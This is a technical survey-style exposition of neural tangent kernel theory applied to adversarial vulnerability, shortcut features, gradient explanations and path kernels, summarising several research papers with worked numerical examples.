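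Tangent kernels tend to have larger eigenvalues for functions that vary slowly over the input space, which is known as spectral bias. Dandi and Jacot (2021), in *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis*, review the evidence for this bias and ask which layers fit the fast variations. The tangent kernel is a sum of one kernel per layer. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, each layer's kernel is a power series in x · x′. They prove that the coefficient of (x · x′)^i is i² times larger for the hidden weights than for the output weights. This is because the gradient for the hidden weights contains the derivative of the activation function, and differentiation amplifies fast variations. The hidden weights therefore contribute nine tenths of the third-degree term. Training only the output weights should slow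 learning most for the fastest variations.

### Perturbations computed without the trained weights

If the closed-form input gradient is accurate, one can use it to attack a network that one has never seen. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this on classifiers with two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and on digit classifiers with ten. For two classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input is the input gradient times a number whose sign depends only on the label y. The attack that changes every pixel by ε is then

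x − yε · sign(∇_x f(x))

and the kernel version puts the closed-form gradient in place of the network's own.

The networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 ReLU units. Only the hidden weights were trainable, while the output weights kept random values of ±1. Tsilivis and Kempe trained on the ten classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 cars and 5,000 planes from CIFAR-10, with three random seeds for each data set. They used the squared loss, the full data set at every step and a learning rate of 0.01, for 100,000 steps. For this architecture the infinite-width kernel has a simple form,

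K(x, x′) = (½ − ψ/2π) x · x′

where ψ is the angle between the two images. Computing the attack therefore took the training data, their labels and the architecture, but no weights at all.

Tsilivis and Kempe plotted the cosine similarity between the kernel's loss gradient and the network's, which was high throughout training, and described a "very strong alignment". At each stage of training, the kernel's perturbations reduced accuracy about as much as the network's did, and by the end both reduced it to 0%. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the cars and planes. Networks with different seeds also had loss gradients close to the kernel's, and hence to each other's. This may explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another of the same architecture.

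The similarity of the gradients is a more demanding test than accuracy under attack. If the entries of two gradients behave like correlated Gaussian numbers, a sign perturbation computed from one has an effect on the other equal to the maximum possible effect times their cosine similarity. If an attack computed from the network's own gradient is twice as strong as needed to flip the decision, an attack computed from the kernel's gradient can flip it with a similarity of only 0.5. An accuracy of 0% therefore does not show that the kernel predicted the gradient well.

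Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the network's initial output before comparing gradients, so their experiment tests only the learned change. This probably mattered little in their networks, because the initial hidden weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives each entry of the initial input gradient a standard deviation of about 0.007. With larger initial weights, a kernel attack would miss a substantial initial response. Tsilivis and Kempe call for a study across more architectures, kernels and data sets.

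### Robust and non-robust kernel features

With the same closed form, we can split a perturbation into contributions from individual eigenfunctions. Tsilivis and Kempe treat each term b_k φ_k(x) as a feature and evaluate it as a classifier on its own. A feature is useful if its sign predicts the class better than always guessing the more common class. Its robustness is its accuracy when an adversary can change each input within the allowed limit, and they call it non-robust if this accuracy is close to zero.

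Tsilivis and Kempe computed the eigenfunctions, or features, of seven infinite-width kernels, five for fully connected networks and two for convolutional ones. They measured how well each feature predicted the class on held-out images, and tested its robustness by attacking it separately. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the class well but failed under attack. To see what the features respond to, Tsilivis and Kempe plotted their gradients at a single image of a car. The fourth feature's gradient seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth's horizontal edges, and the pictures were similar for all seven kernels. The gradients of the useful but non-robust features looked like random noise. These gradients show which input directions matter at that one image, and the same features could have different gradients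 at another.

Training with a fixed kernel fits the top of the spectrum first, so the network should learn the robust features before the fragile ones. This agrees with Tsilivis and Kempe's observation that their networks' loss gradients changed from coherent patterns to noise during training. This order of learning would also explain why networks often become more accurate but less robust as they train.

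The link between large eigenvalues and robustness is an empirical finding and does not hold for every kernel. It holds on the circle if eigenvalues fall with frequency, because a smaller movement can flip the sign of a higher-frequency wave. It fails for the two-pixel kernel pp′ + 2qq′ if p has a standard deviation of 1.2 and q of 1. Flipping the sign of p typically takes a larger change than flipping the sign of q, so p is the more robust feature. But its eigenvalue, averaged over the data, is only 1.44, compared with 2 for q, so training fits p second.

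Could one get a robust classifier by keeping only the robust features? Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by robustness and built a series of kernel classifiers from the top of the ranking. On cars and planes, this gained some robustness, with a best number of features to keep. On the ten digits, they could not reach non-trivial accuracy without giving up robustness. They conclude that robust features of a standard model are unlikely to be enough, at least for the models they studied, and that some form of data augmentation such as adversarial training seems necessary. (Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images, also changes the kernel, so the fixed-kernel formula does not describe it.)

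A sum of robust features can fail to be robust because each feature is robust on only some of the images. Suppose there are three features and three images, all with label 1. Each feature equals −1.8 on a different image and 1 on the other two. An adversary can lower any feature by at most 0.5. Each feature alone is right on two of the three images, even under attack. The sum is 0.2 on every image, so it is always right without an attack, but an adversary can reduce it to −1.3 by lowering all three features at once. Combining the features therefore raises accuracy from two thirds to 100% but lowers robust accuracy from two thirds to zero.

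### Shortcut features

Features with large eigenvalues can be undesirable shortcuts. A shortcut is a property that goes along with the label in the training data but not in general, such as water in the background of most photographs of waterbirds. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcuts have the kernel's largest eigenvalues when most of the training examples contain them.

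Their theorems concern linear networks, for which the infinite-width kernel is proportional to x · x′. The data come in round Gaussian clusters, where cluster k contains a share π_k of the data and has mean μ_k and variance σ_k² in every direction. They replace the sum over training examples by an average over this distribution. Every eigenfunction is then proportional to x · v for some direction v, with eigenvalue

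λ = Σ_k π_k σ_k² + a

Here a is the eigenvalue of the matrix Σ_k π_k μ_k μ_kᵀ for the eigenvector v, and it is zero if v is orthogonal to all the means. Finding these eigenvectors amounts to principal component analysis without subtracting the overall mean. If the means have similar lengths, the directions of the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues, and training fits them first.

Lim and colleagues also show that the advantage outlasts training. For the squared loss and means at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has size

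|w_k| = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (Σ_j π_j σ_j² + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

Suppose each of two classes has a large cluster with the shortcut, containing 45% of the data, and a small cluster without it, containing 5%. If all means have length 1 and all variances are 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.15. After training, the weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the output at the centre of a small cluster is a third of its target.

The imbalance comes from the coefficients b_k, not from stopping early, because every time factor has reached 1. Raising w_k brings the centre of cluster k closer to its target, which reduces the error in proportion to the cluster's size. It also spreads out the outputs within every cluster, which increases the error in proportion to the average variance. When the variances are 0.001, this increase is almost zero and the weights are 0.998 and 0.98. This second result describes the best linear function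 for the data, so it does not depend on the kernel staying constant.

Shortcuts can survive even when nothing rewards a wide margin, although a popular explanation attributes them to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing the network to classify its training examples by a wider margin. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty on large outputs grows, the relative weights of a linear network trained on cross-entropy approach those for the squared loss, which does not reward a wide margin.

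A feature's eigenvalue does not always predict its final influence well, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. If the mean of a large cluster in the example had length 3 instead of 1, its eigenvalue would rise from 0.55 to 4.15, but its final weight would fall from 0.82 to 0.33, because a longer mean reaches its target with a smaller weight.

The evidence for nonlinear networks comes from measurements. Lim and colleagues plotted the gradients of kernel features for two-layer convolutional ReLU networks. In one data set of handwritten digits, 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 had a small patch in the corner, but only 5% of the others did. The features with large eigenvalues concentrated on the patch. For photographs of birds they concentrated on the background, and for a task about hair colour, on the edges of the face or the background.

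They also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and measured how well a labelling g of the training images fits the top of the kernel's spectrum:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖_F)

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The numerator is, up to a constant, the rate at which the squared loss would start to fall if the network began at zero and g were the target. On 500 training images of birds, and likewise on 500 of faces, this score was higher for the shortcut labelling than for the true labels. However, Lim and colleagues found the shortcut labellings by inspecting the network's predictions on test images. The comparison therefore shows that the kernel agrees with what the network ended up doing, and it is weaker evidence that one could have identified the shortcut in advance. They add that the score can fail to detect a shortcut when a stronger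 one is present.

### Kinks in the kernel and grainy gradient maps

A common way to explain an image classifier's decision is to display the input gradient as an image. For ReLU networks the result often looks grainy, and many explanation methods smooth it. The kernel offers a reason for the graininess. Take the kernel from Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments, and let the input move through a training image x_i in a direction at right angles to it. At a distance s from the training image, the kernel is approximately

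K ≈ ½‖x_i‖² − ‖x_i‖ |s|/2π

This has a kink at s = 0, where its slope jumps by ‖x_i‖/π. After training, the response to this direction jumps by c_i times that amount, so it can change abruptly between nearly identical images.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, connect the sharpness of the kernel to the graininess of the map. A sharp kernel makes the output change abruptly as pixel values change, whereas graininess concerns differences between neighbouring pixels of the gradient. Their theorem links the two for images whose neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The proof considers a single training image and replaces the tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖), which has a similar kink. It also approximates the difference between the training image and the explained image by a straight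 line near a point where they are equally bright. Because of these simplifications, the theorem is better read as a prediction to test on real networks.

To test this, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smooth version, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows. They measured graininess by the average spatial frequency of the gradient map. For a convolutional network on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, this frequency was 0.390 with the ReLU and 0.202 with β = 0.9, though these values are meaningful only relative to each other. The frequency also increased with β on average on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten seeds for each data set. To compare networks of similar accuracy, they stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy (60% on Imagenette). Without this limit, the smoother networks were less accurate and the trend was less clear.

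One of Mehrpanah and colleagues' comparisons went against the prediction. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the average frequency was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, a smooth alternative. They suggest that a transformer's kernel may not resemble the Laplace kernel. These experiments vary the activation function and not the kernel itself, so they support the kernel explanation only indirectly.

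Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image reduced the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 for the convolutional ReLU network, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 for its smooth counterpart. In the ReLU network, the smoothing removed part of the actual response at that image, which is a reason to be careful with smoothed explanations.

### When a fixed-kernel model can be robust

All of these experiments leave open whether some choice of network could make a fixed-kernel model robust. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, prove one negative and one positive result. They measure the sensitivity of a model at a test input z by

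S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇_z f(z)‖

To first order, a perturbation whose length is a fraction δ of the input's length changes the output by at most δS(z), where S(z) is the model's sensitivity. A model is called robust here if S(z) stays bounded as the number of training examples N, the input dimension d and the number of weights p all grow. Bubeck and Sellke showed that models that fit noisy data have a sensitivity of at least order √(Nd/p), whatever their architecture. A robust model therefore needs at least about dN weights, but that many might not be enough.

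The negative result concerns random-feature models, which have one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random initial values. Only the output weights change, so the tangent kernel is exactly constant. The result assumes that the labels contain noise, and that the activation function is smooth and its slope does not average to zero over Gaussian inputs. It also assumes that the inputs have fixed length and mean zero, that their distribution is well concentrated, and that N grows more slowly than d^1.5. If the number of hidden units grows faster than both N and d, then S(z) is at least of order N^(1/6) with high probability, and adding more units does not lower this bound.

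The output weights start at zero, so there is no initial response and all of this sensitivity is learned. In the proof, it comes from fitting the noise. Independent noise has a component of similar size along every eigenvector u_k, including those with tiny eigenvalues, so a model that fits its labels exactly has to use every eigenfunction. The theorem applies only to models that fit their labels exactly, and early stopping would leave much of the noise unfitted. The bound also grows slowly. Doubling it takes 64 times as many examples, so it gives little information about the level of sensitivity at any given size.

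The positive result concerns a linearised network with one hidden layer in which only the hidden weights change. Pairs of units with opposite output weights make the initial output zero. Bombari and colleagues assume that the activation function is even (it takes the same value at z and −z) and that the number of hidden units k grows no faster than d. If k is at least of order N, the sensitivity is at most of order log k · √(Nd/p). This bound matches Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound up to the logarithm, so the model is robust once it has slightly more than dN weights.

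Experiments with Gaussian data in 1,000 dimensions agree with both results. Bombari and colleagues compared the activation functions z², which is even, and tanh, which is not, using 400 to 1,600 training examples. For the linearised network, the sensitivity with z² kept falling as they added units, while with tanh it levelled off about ten times higher. The sensitivities still differed visibly on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

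The conditions of the positive theorem are restrictive. With p = 2dk, it guarantees bounded sensitivity only if k exceeds N by a logarithmic factor, and since k can grow no faster than d, the training set has to be small relative to the number of input dimensions. An even activation function also makes the linearised network give the same output for x and −x. This is because its parameter gradient for each hidden unit is, up to a sign, the input times the activation's derivative, and both factors change sign when x is replaced by −x. The model can therefore fit training labels given by the sign of one pixel, but it cannot follow that rule on new inputs. The theorem shows that fixed-kernel models can fit their training data robustly, but it does not require test accuracy, so whether they can also predict well remains open.

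## Directions the training data never vary in

In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every image, so the training data contain no information about how a network should respond to them. A fully connected network still responds to these pixels after training because it responded to them before training. In such directions, most or all of the trained network's response can be left over from initialisation. Part of the proof of this does not require linearisation.

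### Why the weights cannot move there

Take a hidden unit in the first layer with incoming weights w_i. These weights affect the output only through the product w_i · x. Let b_i(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to this product. By the chain rule, the parameter gradient for w_i is b_i(x)x, so a step on training example j gives

w_i′ = w_i − η r_j b_i(x_j) x_j

Each training example changes the first-layer weight vector w_i by a multiple of its input. If all training inputs lie in a subspace P, so does every update, and the component of w_i orthogonal to P, written ŵ_i, keeps its initial value. This holds for any loss and step size, with or without mini-batches, and for any number of layers above the first, however much the tangent kernel changes.

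This no longer holds under weight decay, which also multiplies ŵ_i by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay strength. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.005, less than 1% of the initial ŵ_i remains after 10,000 steps.

The inputs must also be zero along the direction, not merely constant. If we subtract the same average brightness from every pixel, as is common in preprocessing, black corners take a constant negative value, and their weights change at every step and act much like an adjustable constant. The optimiser Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so it does not change the weights on a pixel that is always zero, but it can push weights out of a subspace at an angle to the pixel axes. In a convolutional network, the same small filter scans the whole image and its updates are sums of image patches, so black corners do not keep any weights fixed.

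### How large the leftover response is

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, use the frozen weights to bound the response from below. Their network has d input dimensions and m hidden units:

f(x) = Σ_i u_i max(0, w_i · x)

The output weights u_i have fixed random values of ±1/√m. Only the hidden weights train, by full-batch or stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss for two classes, and their entries start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. The data subspace has d − ℓ dimensions. At any input x_0 in the subspace, with k active hidden units, the part of the input gradient at right angles to P has length at least

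√(kℓ/2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

The proof starts from the off-subspace gradient at x_0, which is the sum of u_i ŵ_i over the active units. Training never used the ŵ_i, and they do not affect which units are active at x_0, so they remain independent Gaussian vectors regardless of the data or the length of training. The sum is therefore Gaussian with variance k/(md) in each of ℓ dimensions, and its squared length averages kℓ/(md). In many dimensions, the squared length of a Gaussian vector rarely falls below half its average. Training can still change which units are active at x_0, and therefore which terms are in the sum, but this hardly affects the sum's length if k stays similar.

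Melamed and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to measure how much of the input space real images leave nearly empty. In MNIST, with d = 784, 86 components cover 90% of the variance and 153 cover 95%. For CIFAR-10, the counts are 98 and 216. If we treat the 631 MNIST directions outside the 153 components as empty and assume that half of the hidden units are active, the theorem guarantees an off-subspace gradient of length at least about 0.45. Its typical length is 0.63.

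Whether this gradient bound is large depends on the network's output. If pixel values are around 1 in size, an image has length 28. If the output is 5, where the derivative of the loss is already below 0.01, then to first order a perturbation of length at most 11 brings the output to zero. That is shorter than the image but still perceptible. The perturbation needed gets smaller relative to the image as d grows, because the image's length grows as √d and the gradient bound does not shrink if k/m and ℓ/d stay fixed.

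The infinite-width kernel cannot predict this response. For a fully connected network with Gaussian weights, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Moving x_0 out of the subspace by the same distance in opposite directions therefore gives the same kernel value with every training input. This means the kernel's slope at x_0 along these directions is zero, unless x_0 is a training input, where the kernel can have a kink. With zero slope, the learned change is also zero, and only the initial response remains. The kernel attacks of Tsilivis and Kempe leave out the initial response, so they would miss it.

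### A perturbation that changes the decision

A large gradient does not guarantee that a small perturbation changes the decision, because a ReLU network's output can bend. The second theorem of Melamed and colleagues therefore constructs a perturbation explicitly:

z = −y_0 α Σ_i sign(u_i) ŵ_i

Here y_0 is the sign of the output at x_0, and α > 0 sets the length. Suppose the output is positive. Random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other when ℓ is much larger than m, so adding z raises the input to every hidden unit with a negative output weight and does not raise the input to any with a positive one. The active negative units then pull the output down, and no unit pushes it up. A sufficient length is

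8√2 · |f(x_0)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights have the opposite sign to f(x_0). The direction of z is the same for every input in the subspace, up to a sign that depends on the predicted class. It generally differs from the gradient, which includes only the active units. Moving along the gradient might switch on other units, and the proof could not control their effect.

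The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which severely limits the number of hidden units. With the MNIST numbers, three hidden units need 567 empty directions and four need 906, so 631 directions allow at most three units. For three units, the sufficient perturbation length is at least 19 times the output, which for an output of 5 is more than three times the length of the image. With d still at 784 in the formula, 1,000 hidden units would need about 655,000 empty directions. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. For networks of ordinary width, the evidence for such perturbations therefore comes from the gradient bound and experiments.

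### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If the leftover response comes from the initial weights, shrinking those weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that the off-subspace gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), where β is the initial standard deviation. Reducing β from the standard 1/√d to 1/(d√2), a factor of about 40 for MNIST, lowers the bound to 1/√d, or 0.036. Weight decay multiplies the bound by (1 − ηλ)^T after T steps. With the values of η and λ above, the bound reaches the same level after about 7,400 steps.

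In the smallest experiment, seven training points lay on a diagonal line in the plane. A network with 100 hidden units, trained in both layers, had a decision boundary that passed close to the points on either side of the line. Dividing the initial weights by 3, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary much further away. Five-layer networks behaved similarly, as did networks trained on a grid of 25 points in a plane in three-dimensional space. One version of the grid experiment placed the plane at height 0.5, which made the third coordinate constant but not zero, so training could still change the weights on that coordinate.

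Melamed and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components, and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions. They measured how large a perturbation had to be to change the network's decision at 200 points. With smaller initial weights in the first layer, perturbations outside the subspace containing the data had to be larger, as did unrestricted ones, but the size needed inside the subspace hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the fragility off the subspace comes from the initial weights. Because the projection placed the digits exactly in a subspace, the experiment does not test the theory on unmodified digits.

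### When the other layers train too

The independence argument also applies to deeper networks with all layers trained by gradient descent. The off-subspace gradient at x_0 is Σ_i b_i(x_0)ŵ_i, and the factors b_i(x_0) do not depend on the ŵ_i. When ℓ is large, the gradient's length is therefore close to ‖b(x_0)‖√(ℓ/d), where b(x_0) is the vector of these factors for all first-layer units. With fixed output weights of ±1/√m, ‖b(x_0)‖ is √(k/m). When later layers train, ‖b(x_0)‖ can change, so the size of the response no longer depends only on the frozen weights.

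In the worked example v(w · x), with (1, 0) as the only training image, the output weight amplified the response to the unused pixel from 1 to 1.272. If the target is 10 instead of 1, gradient flow ends with v ≈ 3.24 and w₁ ≈ 3.08, so the response to the unused pixel more than triples. The output at (1, q) is v(w₁ + q), which changes sign at q ≈ −3.08. If v were fixed at 1, w₁ would have to reach 10, and the sign would change at q = −10.

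In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue that the vulnerability Melamed and colleagues describe comes from finite training and large initial weights. As the weights grow without limit under cross-entropy, their direction approaches one in which every first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the off-subspace weights converge to zero, but these weights become smaller only relative to the growing weights and do not themselves shrink. In the example, as the output c on the training image grows, the response to the unused pixel and the distance to the boundary both grow roughly as √c.

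Training also approaches the limit very slowly. In this example, the time needed to reach an output of c under cross-entropy is roughly e^c/(2c). Doubling the distance to the boundary from 3.08 to about 6 would require an output of about 37 and nearly a hundred billion times as much training. The initial weights therefore still matter for practical training times, as Haldar and colleagues accept.

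Their own theorem describes a different source of vulnerability. The data form clusters, each with its own small random shift out of the main subspace, so the network can learn to use those shifts. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the change per pixel needed to flip a decision goes to zero. In their simulations, smaller initial weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST images with added grey borders, and wider borders made the networks easier to attack, up to a plateau. Frozen weights cannot explain this result, because the border was constant but not black and the filters scanned the whole image.

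### Directions with very little variation

The 631 MNIST directions outside the leading 153 components together contain 5% of the variance, so at least some of them vary. Their average variance is about 78 times smaller than that of the leading components. A linear model with the fixed kernel x · x′ would learn a direction with this average variance about 78 times more slowly.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, prove a similar result for cross-entropy, using logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. Learning the weights in low-variance directions takes more steps as the ratio of the high to the low variance grows. This delay matters when the high-variance directions alone cannot separate the classes. In their example, wing length distinguishes most birds from insects, but telling a hummingbird from a large insect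 requires checking for a beak. A network can reach a low loss from wing length long before it learns to use the beak properly.

Longer training should therefore improve robustness if the weights along these directions change slowly, but not if they are frozen. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Haldar and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off early while accuracy under attack kept rising over 1,000 passes through the data. Accuracy under attack rose faster with an approximate second-order optimiser, which takes larger steps in directions where the loss curves little. It did not improve in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of each mini-batch.

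With the second-order optimiser, MNIST accuracy reached about 80% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Haldar and colleagues compare this with an earlier figure of 3.5% for standard training. Such a large gain should be checked with attacks on the logits, because after very long training the loss gradient can become so small that it rounds to zero. An attack that follows this gradient then fails even if the decision boundary is close.

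### Comparing networks with different seeds

Since the frozen weights are random, two networks trained on the same data from different seeds should have unrelated off-subspace gradients. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, derive a cosine similarity of order 1/√ℓ for the two-layer network above, or about 0.04 with the MNIST numbers. Their proof mistakenly uses a factor of 1/m² for the output weights' contribution to the dot product, when it should be 1/m. Correcting this leaves the order 1/√ℓ unchanged but changes the probability of exceeding their bound. When half of the units are active, the dot product exceeds the bound about 0.5% of the time, rather than with a probability that shrinks exponentially with m.

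This is compatible with the similar loss gradients that Tsilivis and Kempe found across seeds, because their comparison isolates the learned change. Together, the two results suggest that when a perturbation made for one network also fools another, it works mainly through the learned change rather than the frozen weights.

Melamed and Caruana use this to explain text classifiers. They train several extra copies of the classifier from different seeds and compute the gradient with respect to each word's vector. They discard words with very large gradients, which they expect to point mostly off the data, and select the remaining words whose gradients agree best across the copies, measured by average absolute cosine similarity. A common approach instead ranks words by the length of the gradient.

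One test of the method used film reviews from IMDB. Each review has 500 words with 64 numbers per word, giving 32,000 input dimensions, but 6,000 principal components contain essentially all the variance. For a negative review of an action film, the largest gradients were mostly for neutral words, while the method picked out phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". For a malicious PowerShell script, it highlighted the commands that download, decode and run hidden code, whereas the largest gradients were for routine network settings.

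These are individual examples, and the theorem does not cover the film-review classifier, which follows a public tutorial for an LSTM, a recurrent network that applies the same weights to every word. Its first-layer updates are therefore combinations of 64-dimensional word vectors, and an empty direction in the 32,000-dimensional space of whole reviews need not keep any part of the weights from changing during training. Agreement across seeds may still be a useful filter, but it needs a different justification here. Chance agreement is also higher in 64 dimensions, where unrelated vectors have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.1.

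### One direction shared by many inputs

The perturbation z has the same direction for all inputs because the input gradients of a random network have a common component. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies this without assuming that the data lie in a subspace. The hidden weights are the rows of a matrix W and the output weights form a vector a, all Gaussian at initialisation. The input gradient is WᵀD_x a, where D_x is diagonal, with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active at x and a 0 for the others.

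If every unit were active, the gradient would be Wᵀa. Its dot product with the actual gradient is about ½, because about half of the units are active. If we simplify by assuming that activity is independent of the weights, the variance of this dot product is 5/(4m) + 1/d + 2/(md). With m = d = 784, its standard deviation is about 0.05, so the dot product is almost never negative.

One-step adversarial noise is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, so with two classes it points along the gradient of the network's output for one label and against it for the other. The noise for the two classes therefore lies on opposite sides of a plane perpendicular to Wᵀa, so a linear classifier can predict the label from the noise alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for all training examples at once with high probability, both at initialisation and in the lazy regime, if the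 network is wide enough and the input dimension large enough.

When the output weights all have the same size, z is the part of Wᵀa outside the data subspace, up to scale and sign. Zhang and colleagues use the same projection when the input dimension is much larger than the number of training images. The images then span only a small subspace, and the projection separates the perturbed images as well as the noise, because the original images have no component along the projected vector.

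They tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 0.001, meant to keep the weights near their starting point, a linear classifier fitted the noise perfectly throughout training and also worked well on noise from test images. With a learning rate of 0.1, the noise became less separable but was still easier to classify than the images. Part of the decline came from the loss derivatives, which become less informative about the label as the network fits the data. Softening the predicted probabilities when computing the noise restored some of the separability. The noise is expected to contain the true label because the attack uses it, but the theory adds that a single direction is enough to recover the label near initialisation.

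### Curved data and deeper networks

Real images are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues pose the open problem of when small adversarial perturbations exist at right angles to such a surface, and no published proof appears to have settled it. Their argument fails even for the unit circle. The direction (1, 0) leads off the circle at the point (1, 0) but runs along the circle at (0, 1). Training examples near (0, 1) therefore change weights that affect the network's response to moving off the circle at (1, 0), and no direction keeps its initial weights.

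Recent work on networks with more than two layers addresses related questions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies convolutional networks with random weights, so it applies to the initial response but not to what remains after training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses an expansion of a trained network to identify a subspace that contains much of the network's adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, removing this subspace from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. Attacks therefore concentrate in relatively few directions, but these results do not establish whether the training data vary along them.

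*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports 50 mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations of deep image classifiers for each of 100 test images. These need not be 50 separate weaknesses, because even a linear function, which has only one gradient direction, has 50 perpendicular directions that each make an angle with cosine 1/√50 to its gradient. A step along any of these directions changes the decision once it is about seven times as long as the shortest step that would change it, so the lengths of the perturbations matter as much as their number.

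## Summing training gradients along the training path

In the worked example v(w · x), gradient flow raised the response to the unused pixel from 1 to 1.272, but the linearised network predicted no change because its kernel stays fixed. The one-step rule accounts for the whole change if we use the kernel that the network has at each moment of training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived this for any model whose output is a differentiable function of its weights.

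### The path sum and its input gradient

With the loss summed over the training examples, gradient flow moves the weights according to

dθ/dt = −Σ_i r_i(t) ∇_θ f(x_i;θ_t)

By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇_θ f(x;θ_t) · dθ/dt. Substituting the equation above gives

df(x;θ_t)/dt = −Σ_i r_i(t) K_t(x, x_i)

where K_t is the tangent kernel at the weights θ_t. This has the same form as the equation for the linearised network, but K_t now changes over time, so there is no closed-form solution for the errors. We can still integrate both sides over training:

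f(x;θ_T) = f(x;θ_0) − Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ r_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt

This is the path sum, and each term is one example's share of the learned change. An example's share at x is large if the network's error on it and the kernel between it and x were large at the same time. The identity holds at any width, for any differentiable loss, and however much the kernel changes. Computing the path sum requires the weights throughout training, so it cannot predict what an untrained network will learn. If the loss includes a penalty R(θ) on the weights, Domingos adds the term −∫ ∇_θ f(x;θ_t) · ∇R(θ_t) dt, which belongs to no training example.

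Practical training takes finite steps, which introduce an error. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives the error's leading part, which depends on the curvature of the loss.

The errors and the path of the weights do not depend on the test input. Differentiating with respect to x therefore only affects the initial output and the kernel:

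∇_x f(x;θ_T) = ∇_x f(x;θ_0) − Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ r_i(t) ∇_x K_t(x, x_i) dt

This version needs smooth hidden units. It fails, for example, for the ReLU model f(x;s) = max(0, x − s), whose only weight is the threshold s, which starts at 1. Training on the single example x = 2 with target 2 lowers s to 0. At the test input 0.5, the output rises from 0 to 0.5 and the slope from 0 to 1. The kernel between 0.5 and 2 is 0 until s falls below 0.5 and 1 afterwards, so the path sum for the output correctly gives 0.5. But the kernel's derivative with respect to the test input is 0 except when s = 0.5, so the integral for the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

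If we replace the ReLU with a smooth version, that instant becomes a short period during which the kernel is very steep, and this period contributes the missing 1. In a ReLU network, we have to add a jump to the integral each time a boundary between linear regions crosses x. Alternatively, we can compute the path sum for the output at two nearby inputs and take the difference.

### Recovering what the linearisation missed

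In the network v(w · x), with weights in the order (v, w₁, w₂), the parameter gradient is (w · x, vp, vq) at x = (p, q) and (w₁, v, 0) at the training image (1, 0). Their dot product is

K_t(x, x_1) = w₁(w · x) + v²p

and its derivative with respect to x is (v² + w₁², w₁w₂). At the start of training this is (1, 0), the value that the linearised network uses throughout. Since w₂ stays at 1, the second component grows along with w₁.

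The learned change in the response to q is therefore −∫ r w₁ dt. Under gradient flow, −r w₁ equals dv/dt, so this change is v(T) − v(0) = 0.272. For the response to p, the integrand −r(v² + w₁²) is the rate of change of vw₁, which rises from 0 to 1. Adding these changes to the initial response (0, 1) gives (1, 1.272), the trained network's input gradient.

The amplification rate, −r w₁, peaks at about t = 0.55, when the error is roughly half its initial size. The rate is zero at the start of training because w₁ is zero, and it fades at the end because the error does.

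### Is the trained network a kernel machine?

A kernel machine is a model of the form Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b, with a fixed coefficient a_i for each training example and a constant b. (Some versions apply a further function to the result.) Domingos brings the path sum into this form by multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel integrated over training:

K_path(x, x_i) = ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x_i) dt

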